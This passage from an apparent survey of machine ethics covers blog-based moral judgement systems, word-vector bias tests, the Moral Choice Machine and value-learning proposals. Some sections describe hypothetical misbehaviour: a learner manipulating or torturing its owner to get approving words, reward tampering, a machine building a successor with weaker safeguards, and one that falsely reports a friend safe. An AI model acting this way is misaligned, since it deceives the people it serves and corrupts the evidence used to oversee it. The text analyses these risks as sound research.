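Later versions of the system look less at whether people like an act and more at what happens to them after it. *Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010), a paper from the same research group, gives the example of "stealing money". The program searches for the Japanese verb with five different endings, which express meanings like "because" and "since", and collects up to 500 short extracts from a search engine for each. It then counts the words for emotions and consequences. For stealing money, it found nine emotion words, including three for anger and two for sadness, and the most common consequences were punishment and reprimand.

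The emotion words come from a dictionary that Akira Nakamura compiled from Japanese literature. It has ten categories: joy, anger, sadness, fear, shame, fondness, dislike, excitement, relief and surprise. The researchers made the list of consequences themselves, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. According to Kohlberg, people first judge an act by whether it leads to punishment, and then by what they stand to gain from it. Later they care about the approval of others and about law and order, and finally some reason from a social contract or from universal principles. The list has 134 words and phrases in five opposed pairs: praise and reprimand, award and penalty, social approval and disapproval, legal and illegal, forgivable and unforgivable.

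These words mostly fit the early stages of Kohlberg's theory, so the program's judgements resemble those he attributed to young children. Komuda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a child who has to stay in for a day after killing his hamster and for a week after eating sweets before dinner, and who concludes that eating the sweets was worse. They also note that assassins are paid for killing. Word counts don't distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones, but the researchers hoped later versions would take motives and intentions into account.

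Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, describe a more careful version of the search:

1. The program splits the input into a noun, a particle and a verb, and puts the verb into 15 conditional forms. "Steal a car" becomes a set of phrases that all mean roughly "if someone steals a car".
2. It looks for these phrases in a corpus of Japanese blogs containing 5.5 billion words, and takes up to 100 extracts for each.
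3. It removes repeated sentences and those that are very short or very long.
4. It searches what is left for words on the two lists, but only counts a word if it comes after the act, and ignores it if the phrase contains a negation.
5. It compares the number of good words with the number of bad ones.

The rule about order is meant to handle sentences such as one about a man who was unhappy for years until he married a nice girl. Without the rule, his earlier unhappiness would count against the marriage.

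If g is the number of good words and b the number of bad ones, the share of good words is:

p = g / (g + b)

In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, Rzepka and Araki (2014) count an act as good if p is above two thirds, bad if p is below one third, and ambiguous otherwise. The system avoids ambiguous acts. This is a sensible precaution for most household jobs, but avoiding an act is not always safe, for example when the act is pulling a child away from a hot stove. Rzepka and Araki also describe an output on a scale from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). They don't give the conversion from p, but the simplest would be 10p − 5.

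"Killing time" is the researchers' standard example of why a program needs this search. A program that reacts only to the word "killing" would classify the act as dangerous. The search instead counts the good and bad words that people write after the whole phrase. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds 24 good words, such as "fun" and "relaxed", and 16 bad ones, such as "guilty" and "bored". Then p is 0.6 and the score is +1, which makes the act ambiguous. This fits the researchers' view that killing time depends heavily on context and shouldn't count as bad.

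They also say that the emotion words let the system treat hitting a friend as completely different from hitting one's own knee. Suppose the search for hitting a friend finds 6 good words and 34 bad ones, many of them about anger and shame. Then p is 0.15, and the act scores −3.5. The search for hitting one's knee might find 9 good words, from people who laughed about it, and 11 bad ones, so p is 0.45 and the verdict is ambiguous.

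The second result depends on bloggers writing lightly about a sore knee. If most of them wrote about how miserable it made them, with 4 good words to 16 bad ones, p would be 0.2 and the program would classify the accident as immoral. Emotion words alone don't distinguish a misfortune from a wrong. The list of social consequences should help, since people aren't fined for bumping a knee. But in 2015 Rzepka and Araki added "being killed" to that list because it improved the overall results, though they noted that it is just a very bad outcome.

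Some counts in the 2010 experiment show a related problem. Joy and excitement were the most common emotions after "killing a criminal", with 8 of the 39 emotion words each, just ahead of fear with 7. Joy also came first for "deceiving somebody", with 12 of 37. Some of these words may describe the pleasure of the person who committed the act, which isn't evidence that anyone approves. Others are probably noise, because joy was also the most common emotion after "being deceived". When joy appeared after "killing 3 people", Komuda and colleagues suggested that the search might have found a game review.

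### How often the system agreed with people

In 2014 Rzepka and Araki reported 77.8% accuracy for their approach, citing a 2012 conference paper but not saying how many acts or raters were involved. *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment* (Rzepka and Araki, 2012) describes an evaluation from the same year with a similar best result, 77%. Seven Japanese people aged 22 to 29, six of them men, rated 72 acts from −5 to +5 or marked them as dependent on context. The acts came from textbooks of applied ethics, together with less controversial variants, such as eating a cow alongside killing one. The researchers counted an act as bad if its average rating was below −2.5, good if above +2.5, and ambiguous in between. About 30% of the acts were ambiguous, fewer than they had expected.

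They then compared several versions of the program with the raters:

| Version | Verdicts that matched the raters |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 55.1% |
| Blog corpus, all emotion words in the dictionary | 40.7% |
| Blog corpus, social consequences only | 70.3% |
| Blog corpus, 145 common emotion words | 77% |

The full dictionary contained 1,677 expressions, many of them old or rare. Cutting it to 145 nearly doubled the agreement, so the result depends heavily on which words a person keeps. Somebody also has to decide that anger is bad, that praise is good and which words express them. The program applies those decisions to every act, although the researchers describe the method as needing no programming of moral rules.

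The 77% probably also slightly overestimates how well the program would do on new acts, because it is the best result from several versions tested on one small set. The blog corpus contained much less text about many acts than the search engine found, and a high rate of agreement is easier to reach if the program gives no verdict on the difficult ones. Rzepka and Araki's *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus* reports a nearly identical figure of 77.78%, but this is how often Rzepka agreed with the program about people's motives for an act.

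The 2015 experiments reused 68 of the acts and gave partial credit for near misses. A verdict that matched the raters' scored 1 point, a neighbouring one (such as "ambiguous" for an act the raters called bad) scored half a point, and an opposite one scored nothing. A program that got 6 acts out of 10 right, 3 nearly right and 1 completely wrong would score 75% under this rule, compared with 60% if only exact matches counted and 90% if near misses counted as matches. The researchers also tried different thresholds and found that calling an act ambiguous only when p was between 40% and 60% did slightly better than the two-thirds rule.

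The more careful search reduced the number of opposite verdicts from 6 to 2, but its F-score, which falls with both wrong and missing answers, was slightly lower than the old version's (0.445 against 0.467). This may be a good trade-off for a safety valve, since calling a bad act good is worse than giving no answer.

The two remaining opposite verdicts had identifiable causes. The program and the raters differed on preventing conception because most of the bloggers who wrote about the consequences were describing how their pets had reacted. It rated preventing war as bad because it found few examples, and one was a statement that it isn't enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted both words as bad consequences of preventing war.

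Another weakness of the method is that it relies on ordinary people's experiences, so it has the least evidence about some of the worst acts. Few bloggers have committed crimes as serious as assassination. For "killing a president", none of the sentences that the program found contained a word from its lists, so it had nothing to count.

### Whether the majority is right

In 2005 Rzepka and Araki wrote that their central assumption, that the majority is always correct, was perhaps not perfect, but "we keep it till it works". They thought that common errors were harmless, and gave the example of the exact height of Mount Everest, which few people know and which makes no difference to their lives. But a common moral error, such as the belief that some group of people deserves contempt, does affect everyday life.

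By 2014 the assumption had narrowed to a more plausible one, that most people express ethically correct opinions about how others behave, even when they are wrong about their reasons. People who break a promise may make excuses they wouldn't accept from a neighbour, so opinions about others are probably a better guide than conduct. But the program counts any emotion that follows the act, including the relief of the person who broke the promise, so it collects more than opinions about others.

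In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet set out a mathematical reason to trust a crowd. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A large crowd cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but makes a shared error look more certain. Independence matters too, because a thousand bloggers who repeat the same newspaper column add little to what the columnist wrote.

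Rzepka and Araki raised some of these doubts themselves. They cited James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which gives cases where groups do worse than individuals, for instance when a charismatic person influences them. They thought Japanese bloggers, who are usually anonymous, state their opinions openly, but they couldn't say whether the average blogger represents Japanese society. They noted that some groups regarded Osama bin Laden as a hero while others wanted him dead, so the program's judgement depends on whose writing it reads. *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* (Rzepka, Li and Araki, 2018) describes a first attempt to extend the system from Japanese to English and Chinese.

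They proposed correcting popular delusions by checking the crowd's beliefs against reliable sources such as highly cited scientific papers, and later also against the law. This could correct false beliefs about what an act causes, such as whether a medicine works. It would help less with their own example of lying, because people disagree about when loyalty or safety outweighs honesty, and scientific papers don't settle that. A lie about where someone is hiding can save that person from a murderer, but a machine could tell the same lie to the police to protect a criminal.

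Despite these doubts, they hoped that such systems could make unbiased decisions "morally superior" to those of the average person, because a machine can consult millions of experiences and has no motive to avoid inconvenient ones. Condorcet's arithmetic supports this hope only for biases that differ between people. Research on word vectors soon showed that written text also contains many biases that people share.

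### Associations in word vectors

Psychologists measure some of these biases with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped. The difference in speed suggests that they associate flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, whatever they would say if asked.

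Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this test to word vectors, and the final version of their paper appeared in *Science* in 2017. They replaced reaction times with cosine similarities. The vectors came from a widely used model trained on text from the web, in which each word has 300 numbers. Their Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is:

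s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The size of the effect is the difference between the average associations of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the associations of all the target words:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

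Here is a small invented example with two flowers and two insects:

| Word | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| tulip | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| moth | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.206, gives a d of about 1.94. The largest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the flowers have the same association value and all the insects share a different one.

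A permutation test then checks how likely such a difference is to arise by chance. It divides the same words into two groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four words can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the real division gives 0.40, so the probability is one in six, which is weak evidence. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, so a difference that only the real division produces would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

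Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases in this way. Some are harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects, but others are prejudices, such as associating European-American names more strongly than African-American names with pleasant words. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes another of their results, in which words like "executive" and "career" were closer to male names and words, while "home" and "family" were closer to female ones.

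This was better evidence than the Quixote experiments for the hypothesis that text contains a culture's tacit values. The model had learned from ordinary web text that nobody had written to teach a machine, and it picked up attitudes that writers seldom state outright. However, it learned the prejudices in the same way as the harmless preferences. The same formula measures associations for flowers and for people's names, and the vectors don't show which associations a society is ashamed of.

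Joanna Bryson argued that this follows from what meaning is. The work extends a view of language in which a word's meaning is exactly how people use it. Bryson (2016) concluded that a word's meaning includes emotional associations and prejudice as well as its dictionary definition, so AI that learns from large corpora will absorb all of these. Arvind Narayanan drew the same conclusion in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The draft of the paper also had "necessarily" in its title, but the published title states only that the results contain "human-like biases". The experiments support the more cautious title, since they found these biases in particular sets of words and vectors but didn't show that every possible corpus must contain them.

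The career result can also be read in two ways. The association partly reflects who has held which jobs, and a program that estimates how many executives are women needs that information, but a program that selects applicants for an executive post would do harm if it treated the same association as a standard. Word vectors record only the associations between words, so the user has to decide whether to treat them as descriptions or norms.

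According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. This is more a reason to doubt the exact effect sizes (d) than the existence of associations that also appear in tests on people.

### The Moral Choice Machine

In 2019, Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt adapted this kind of test to produce moral judgements. Their Moral Choice Machine uses sentence vectors, which represent a whole sentence as one list of numbers, so "kill" can affect the numbers differently in "kill time" and "kill people". It compares an act with two answers to a question about it, rather than with pleasant and unpleasant words.

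Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, describe the procedure. The researchers put the act into a set of question templates, such as "Should I…?" and "Is it okay to…?", each with a positive and a negative answer. For each question, the program subtracts the score of the negative answer from the score of the positive one. The average over all n questions is the act's moral bias. With cosine similarity as the score, this is:

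bias = (1/n) × Σ [cos(question, yes) − cos(question, no)]

This is the single-word association s from the earlier test, with a question in place of the word and the two answers in place of the attribute sets. An invented example with two questions shows how it works:

| Question | Similarity to "yes" answer | Similarity to "no" answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I kill time? | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
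| Is it okay to kill time? | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Should I kill people? | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| Is it okay to kill people? | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Killing time has a bias of 0.05 and killing people a bias of −0.08, so the program leans towards "yes" for killing time and "no" for killing people. Asking the question in several ways makes the result depend less on any one template's wording.

The results were often sensible. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) sum them up: the machine had learned that killing living beings is objectionable but killing time is fine, that one should eat but not eat dirt, and that one should spread information but not misinformation. The Hokkaido system judged killing time by looking up what people wrote after doing it. The Darmstadt system needed no search because its trained sentence vectors already captured enough about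 how people use the phrase.

The researchers described what they had extracted as "deontological" reasoning, which judges acts right or wrong regardless of their consequences. The questions are about acts, not outcomes, which makes the method nearly the opposite of counting punishments and tears. But the program only measures whether a question resembles one answer slightly more than another, and does not reason about duties. The same number could come from a moral rule, fear of the consequences or a habit of phrasing.

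Eating dirt is unwise and perhaps disgusting, but it usually wrongs nobody. "Should I?" is a question about prudence and manners as well as morality, so a negative score doesn't show whether an act is unwise, rude or immoral. The emotion counts had a similar problem with the sore knee, although they could at least be compared with a separate list of social penalties.

The 2019 version could only judge simple acts with a single verb and rank acts with some surrounding context. Schramowski and colleagues then replaced its sentence vectors with vectors from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and argued that a model that represents meaning better also captures the moral values in text more accurately. Much larger language models can now discuss moral questions in full sentences, and many researchers have since studied whose judgements these models reproduce.

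Better vectors don't make a verdict easier to check. When the Hokkaido program got contraception wrong, Rzepka and Araki could read the sentences it had counted and find the ones about pets. They regarded this as one of the main advantages of keeping a machine's knowledge in ordinary language. If blog posts about pets had lowered the score for contraception in the Moral Choice Machine, the researchers would have seen only the lower score, with no list of sentences to check.

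## Writing as evidence of what people want

The Hokkaido and Darmstadt programs produced verdicts on acts, but a robot would have needed a further rule to decide what to do with them. Writers on the risks of advanced AI, mostly between 2011 and 2017, instead imagined a machine built to serve people's values but not told what those values were. It would read a novel or a court record for clues about its own goal.

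Bostrom illustrates this in *Superintelligence* with a sealed envelope. In a retelling by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, someone writes down a description of a set of values, seals it in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising whatever values it describes. The AI doesn't know what the description says, but it can form hypotheses and give them probabilities, for example by studying the person who wrote it. As it learns more, the AI revises its estimate of what the goal requires, but the goal stays the same.

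### How a value learner decides

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put this idea into mathematics. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey argued against simply using reinforcement learning, because of problems such as reward hacking. He proposed giving the agent many candidate utility functions instead of one. It weighs each candidate by its probability given the evidence, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In simplified notation:

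value of a = Σ P(h | D, a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

Here a is an action and D is everything the agent has observed so far. The outer sum is over the complete histories h that could follow, and the inner sum is over the candidate utility functions U. For each history, the agent works out how good that history would be under each candidate and how probable the candidate would be given that history.

A single sentence in a novel can change what such an agent does. In an invented example, a household robot has to decide whether to open a letter addressed to the family's daughter, who is away. It considers two hypotheses. Under "convenience", people only care about getting their news quickly. Under "privacy", they also mind who reads their letters. The robot gives convenience a probability of 0.8 and privacy 0.2. Then it reads a novel in which a housekeeper opens a letter, finds a job offer inside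 and runs to tell the young woman it was meant for, who replies:

*"You had no business opening it, whatever it said."*

Suppose that 5% of scenes like this would contain such a complaint if convenience were the truth about people, and 40% if privacy were. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(privacy | complaint) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 0.67

The complaint is informative because the news was good. Bad news might have upset the young woman under either hypothesis.

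Suppose that opening the letter is worth 10 under convenience and −20 under privacy, and that leaving it shut is worth 0 under both. Before the robot reads the novel, opening the letter has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the robot would open it. Afterwards, the expected utility is about −10, so the robot leaves the letter shut.

The robot could also phone the daughter to ask. If calling subtracts 1 from the outcome's value and always settles the question, asking is worth about 2.3 after the novel, more than either other choice. Asking would also have been the best choice before the novel, when it was worth 7. With these numbers, the robot asks whenever its probability for convenience is between 10% and 95%. Above 95% it opens the letter without asking, so a robot trained on stories in which nobody ever scolds a housekeeper would become confident enough to open the letter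 even when that is rude.

The example compares points across two theories of what people value, which requires hard choices that Bayes' rule doesn't settle. If the privacy theory scored an opened letter at −2 instead of −20, opening it would still score higher than leaving it shut, even after the complaint. Soares (2015) notes in *The Value Learning Problem* that toy models of agents unsure which utility function is the true one strongly resemble the problem of combining votes.

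The result also depends on which utility functions are in the pool of candidates. A participant in *Superintelligence 21*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's section on value learning, asked why anyone should expect the pool to include an adequate one. If people think that parents may open a child's letters but housekeepers may not, both of the robot's hypotheses are wrong, and reading more novels will only make the robot more confident in whichever fits slightly better.

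### Tampering with the evidence

A machine can learn its goal from what people say without having a reason to manipulate what they say. *Superintelligence 21* compares two machines whose owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might care about hearing the word, in which case it would gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about a goal it can't observe directly, so tricking the owner would gain it nothing and make the evidence less reliable.

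One participant rejected the distinction, arguing that the owner's shouts of "Friendly!" create the machine's positive examples, so torturing him until he shouts it is a perfectly valid generalisation from the data. The reply was that torture would produce another training example but would not make the action an instance of what the machine is supposed to identify. That answer holds only if someone designs the machine to represent the owner's words separately from his values.

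Dewey's formalism offers some protection, because an agent that updates correctly can't expect to push its beliefs in a direction of its choosing. Before the robot turns the page, it gives the complaint a probability of 0.12. If the complaint appears, privacy rises to 0.67, and if it doesn't, privacy falls to about 0.14. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average is 0.2, the same as before the robot turned the page. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later critique, accepts this point but argues that it helps only if people understand and trust the overarching utility function. An agent with a starting utility function and rules for updating it may develop in surprising directions, including ones that resemble tampering with its own rewards. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) set out the conditions under which certain agents have this problem and described an "indifferent"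 agent that avoids it.

Old books, such as Jane Austen's novels, have an advantage as evidence of what people want, because a machine can't change what was written in them. By contrast, it may be able to change what its owner says by flattering or frightening them.

### Russell's case for the written record

In a 2015 essay for Edge, a website that published scientists' and writers' answers to one large question each year, Russell explained how a machine could learn values by inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably acting on it. A robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that coffee is desirable to her in some circumstances, but it doesn't come to want coffee itself.

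As one reason for optimism, he argued that most of what people have written or filmed is data about human actions and, crucially, about our attitudes to those actions. He compared this with customary international law, which depends on what states customarily do from a sense of obligation, not merely because it suits them. Attitudes add information that a restaurant script lacks, because the reactions of waiters and policemen show which of a diner's usual steps are norms.

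He also proposed making the machine averse to risk and giving it very broad priors, meaning that it starts with many hypotheses about human values and rules out few of them. Before any serious action, it would then talk to us at length and undertake "an extended exploration of our literature and history". The example of the robot with the letter shows why this could work. A bad mistake is much worse than the trouble of finding out, so an uncertain machine has a reason to find out first, and a risk-averse one would go on asking even when it was more than 95% sure. But the machine is cautious only while it is uncertain, so if the library is misleading, it will finish reading and act on mistaken conclusions about our values.

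Russell (2017) returned to the subject in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, where he said that human writing is mostly about people doing things and "other people getting upset about it". He said that machines could not yet read with understanding, but that very soon after they could, they would have read everything people have ever written.

In the talk, he proposed that the machine's only objective is to realise human values, that it doesn't know what they are, and that it learns about them mainly by observing human choices. He answered the worry that people are bad examples by saying that the machine need not copy them. For example, a passport official may take bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A machine that had learned why he took them would help him pay for the school, and wouldn't take bribes itself. Quixote, trained on stories of officials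 taking bribes, would have learned to take them.

In the questions afterwards, Russell said that the machine would understand that books are "very biased" as evidence, since they are only about kings, princes and elite white men. He was relying on the machine to correct for this, which requires information about who wrote books, who could afford to publish them and who is missing from them. Much of that information also comes from books. Historians face the same difficulty and make progress, though they start with a lifetime's knowledge of people.

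Russell's slides for another talk, *AI*, list "vast amounts of evidence" about human behaviour and attitudes, just above a reminder that humans are nasty, irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. They also describe a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person who knows the robot is learning has a reason to teach it instead of just doing the task well. The people who wrote stories for Quixote were teaching in this sense. A machine that learns from a library, however, learns almost entirely from people who did not know it would read their work and so were not trying to teach it.

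### Davis and the admirable dead

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) suggested choosing a collection of admirable people who have died. The machine would already have read all their biographies on the web, and its makers would instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis specified dead people because he expected Bostrom to object that a machine could manipulate the preferences of the living.

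He thought the rule resembled one of the ways people gain a moral sense, was easy to explain, and had a firm enough basis to make bizarre results unlikely. He meant it only as a minimal standard that would stop a superintelligence from exterminating or enslaving us. He admitted that it required an AI that understood a great deal. He also thought that a machine able to understand human morality could easily be made to follow it, a claim others disputed.

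The rule works well for the acts Davis had in mind, such as exterminating humanity. Any biography of Florence Nightingale makes it fairly clear that she would have objected to that. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post, suggests a harder case, in which tiny robots distribute morphine to spare wild animals from suffering.

Suppose this were put to a panel of Jeremy Bentham, Rachel Carson and Florence Nightingale. Bentham held that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer. Carson's *Silent Spring* attacked the careless spraying of pesticides. Nightingale devoted herself to the sick and kept a pet owl, but her biographers report little about her views on pain in the wild. If the machine estimates the chance of serious disapproval at 0.3 for Bentham, 0.9 for Carson and 0.5 for Nightingale, and their opinions are independent, the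 probability that at least two would seriously disapprove is 0.60.

These numbers depend on how the machine describes the plan. If it calls the plan "relieving injured animals of pain" instead of "drugging every wild creature", the estimates might be 0.6 for Carson and 0.3 for Nightingale, and the probability of a disapproving majority would fall to about 0.34. Davis's rule doesn't specify how sure the machine has to be, so it is unclear whether the rule forbids the plan at either probability.

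Carson died in 1964 and never heard of such robots, so she had no opinion of them, and a rule that forbids only what people would disapprove of might permit them. To predict what she would have thought, the machine must imagine explaining the plan to her, and her answer will depend partly on the explanation. Manipulation, which Davis hoped to exclude by choosing dead people, can therefore again influence the answer. Soares describes a similar danger in asking what people would decide after hearing more moral arguments, because a powerful search for persuasive arguments may find some that are extremely persuasive and wrong.

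The forum post concludes that anyone who uses the rule must choose the right people for the panel, extrapolate their opinions and combine them. It points out that the panel members need not be dead, because "what a living person as of 2015 would have seriously disapproved of" would work equally well. The fixed date protects the standard. The post also describes a possible loophole: a machine forbidden to do anything immoral could build another machine with slightly weaker safeguards. Many people might call that foolish but not immoral, and few of the admirable dead people on the panel ever considered the question.

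Davis wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. But many respectable people in 1700 accepted slavery, so a panel of them might not forbid it, even though the rule is meant to prevent such things. Today's makers would presumably choose better people, but then the machine's moral guidance would come partly from the makers' own values and not just from the biographies, as Davis proposed.

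In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala recalls that American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After aeroplanes were invented, a machine that knew only this recorded preference would have had to treat every flight across the country as a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because landowners lost little and a new kind of travel became possible. To reach the same conclusion, a machine would need to know both that people cared about owning the air and why.

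de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that human values have a rational structure which allows a machine to infer some of them from others. For example, if landowners mainly want quiet and privacy, it can predict that they will object to a helicopter hovering over the garden but not to an airliner seven miles up. This would help Davis's rule with inventions that affect familiar interests. The morphine robots are harder because they set the panel's values against each other.

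### Proposals that did not depend on reading

Most other writers on value learning left the source of the evidence open or expected it to come from somewhere other than books. *Superintelligence 21* summarises several criteria from Bostrom's book that could define what a value learner is trying to find. The one closest to learning from text came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his proposal, the programmers give the machine the goal "F", where F is a thing that people talk about, and the machine treats their words as information about it. If a programmer tells the machine that F means making people smile, the machine can conclude that he has described F badly. Both a library and a conversation with the programmers would be useful evidence about F.

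Paul Christiano's criterion is the values that a particular virtual human would report after using enormous computing power to think them over. The AI's makers would specify this virtual human mathematically, as the simplest system that matches high-resolution data about a real person. Biographies couldn't supply such data. A great many different minds would fit everything we know about Bentham, for example, and they might report different values.

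In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposes that a machine adopt whatever other AIs elsewhere in the universe value, which it would work out by modelling them internally. This "Hail Mary" criterion makes no use of human writing. Bostrom offers it as a less ideal solution that may be easier to carry out than the best ones.

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, called for "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further normalisation and reflection. "Inheritance" means that the machine's goals start from people's actual values, in all their detail, rather than from a simple invented principle. In *Value is Fragile* he asked for the inheritance to include both morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people criticise and revise their moral views. A machine that inherited the morals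 of 1700 would need the metamorals too if it were to work out the case against slavery for itself.

Yudkowsky's position allows for an AI that learns values by reading, though his abstract doesn't mention it. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* explains that his claim about how much information human values contain applies to an AI that must be complete without looking at humans any further. An AI that keeps learning could get the information from people or their writing. He was more worried about what it would conclude. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines an AI that learns from examples of happy, smiling humans. It makes people smile, and everything looks fine until it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

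Nate Soares, at the same institute, also had in mind labelled examples, in which people rate outcomes as good or bad, and machines that infer what their operators want from a model of the operators. He recounts a classic parable about a program trained to recognise photographs of tanks hidden in a wood. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Examples can mislead a value learner in the same way, particularly about things too obvious for anyone to include. Literature also leaves such things out, and few novels about love mention that the lovers want each other to have minds.

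Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind the OpenCog project, relied least on books. In his Value Learning Thesis, published in October 2015, he considered an AI that grows from below human intelligence to the human level. He argued that it would very probably end up acting on human values if people taught it those values thoroughly and fairly consistently as it grew, and if it had little computing power to spare. He reasoned that human values are so complicated that faking them would take more effort than having them. A month later, he applied the thesis to OpenCog in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*.

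Goertzel specified that the teaching must take place in the system's own dealings with people in real situations, not "just in the abstract", so reading about kindness would not be enough. He did want to state most of the system's top-level goals in ordinary language and tell it to take the words as referring to general concepts in human culture. That resembles the F criterion, and a system would probably need to know a lot about human culture to follow that instruction.

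### What a sentence is evidence of

People's values are not fully consistent, which is a problem for all these proposals, and using writing as evidence adds further difficulties. Sotala notes that people violate the axioms of utility theory, so they have no consistent utility function for a machine to discover. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would receive the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five and got the two. An observer who assumed that they were choosing well would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

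Russell gave a similar example from the board game Go. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, made a move that lost him a game against a machine, but he didn't want to lose. His moves alone would also be consistent with wanting to lose but being bad at losing. Writing can settle cases like this, because people say what they were trying to do. It is less help with the addict, who may long for the drug in Monday's diary entry and curse it in Tuesday's. The value learner's formula assumes that one of its candidate sets of values is correct, so it will favour whichever best predicts the diary, which may not be the one the addict would choose to live by.

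Goertzel expected his system to resolve most contradictions in favour of modern culture over older values such as tribal loyalty, because modern values are more visible in the behaviour it would observe. He acknowledged that the goals he proposed closely matched his own. A machine that learned from a library might well resolve the contradictions differently, since the values most visible there depend on which books people kept.

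People also write for many reasons besides reporting what they think. The complaint about the letter raised the robot's probability for privacy from 0.2 to 0.67 because it was eight times as likely under privacy as under convenience. But if the young woman in the novel is hiding an affair, she would object to anyone opening her letters under either hypothesis. If the likelihood is 0.4 under both, the probability stays at 0.2. The robot therefore has to understand the plot before it can use the sentence as evidence. It also has to understand that novelists need quarrels and invent more of them than occur in ordinary life.

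Other kinds of writing are slanted in other ways. Petitions exaggerate grievances, and obituaries leave out the dead person's faults. Biographers often admire their subjects and may credit them with the biographer's own opinions, which matters a lot for Davis's rule. Even a sincere writer may be mistaken about the facts. Soares imagines an operator who asks a machine to hide a friend in danger. The machine abandons the friend, reports that he is safe and spends the savings on improving the operator's life. If the operator then wrote a letter of thanks, it would be sincere, but a machine that took it at face value would conclude that he was happy with what had actually happened.

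Finally, the makers have to define what the machine is looking for. Davis quotes Bostrom's remark that the definition of a moral term must eventually "bottom out in the AI's programming language", and compares it with arguments from the 1960s that a computer could never be intelligent because it only manipulates registers. Davis had a point, since a machine that understands stories will have some concept of disapproval. But "what these people would have disapproved of" could mean what they would have told an interviewer, what they would have felt, or what they would have concluded after a year's thought. These answers agree about a massacre but may all differ about the morphine robots, and the biographies don't indicate which one the makers meant.

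A machine may also lose the concepts that define its goal as it learns more. Soares gives the example of a system that learns the goal of making diamond from examples that count carbon atoms. When it moves to a better theory of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms and so lose track of its goal. He calls this problem ontology identification. It comes up constantly with old books. A Victorian biography may report that its subject feared dishonour more than death. A machine that explains people in terms of brain cells would have to work out what in its own model corresponds to dishonour, and whether it should still avoid that.

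## Whether understanding human values leads a machine to act on them

Davis's rule about admirable dead people requires a machine to work out what Florence Nightingale would have condemned and then refrain from doing it. A machine might learn what she would have condemned by reading, but it will use that knowledge to behave well only if understanding morality leads to following it, or if its makers can easily get it to act on what it understands. Writers on AI risk argued about this between 2013 and 2016, and again in 2023, when language models could already give sensible answers to moral questions.

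### Two optimistic arguments

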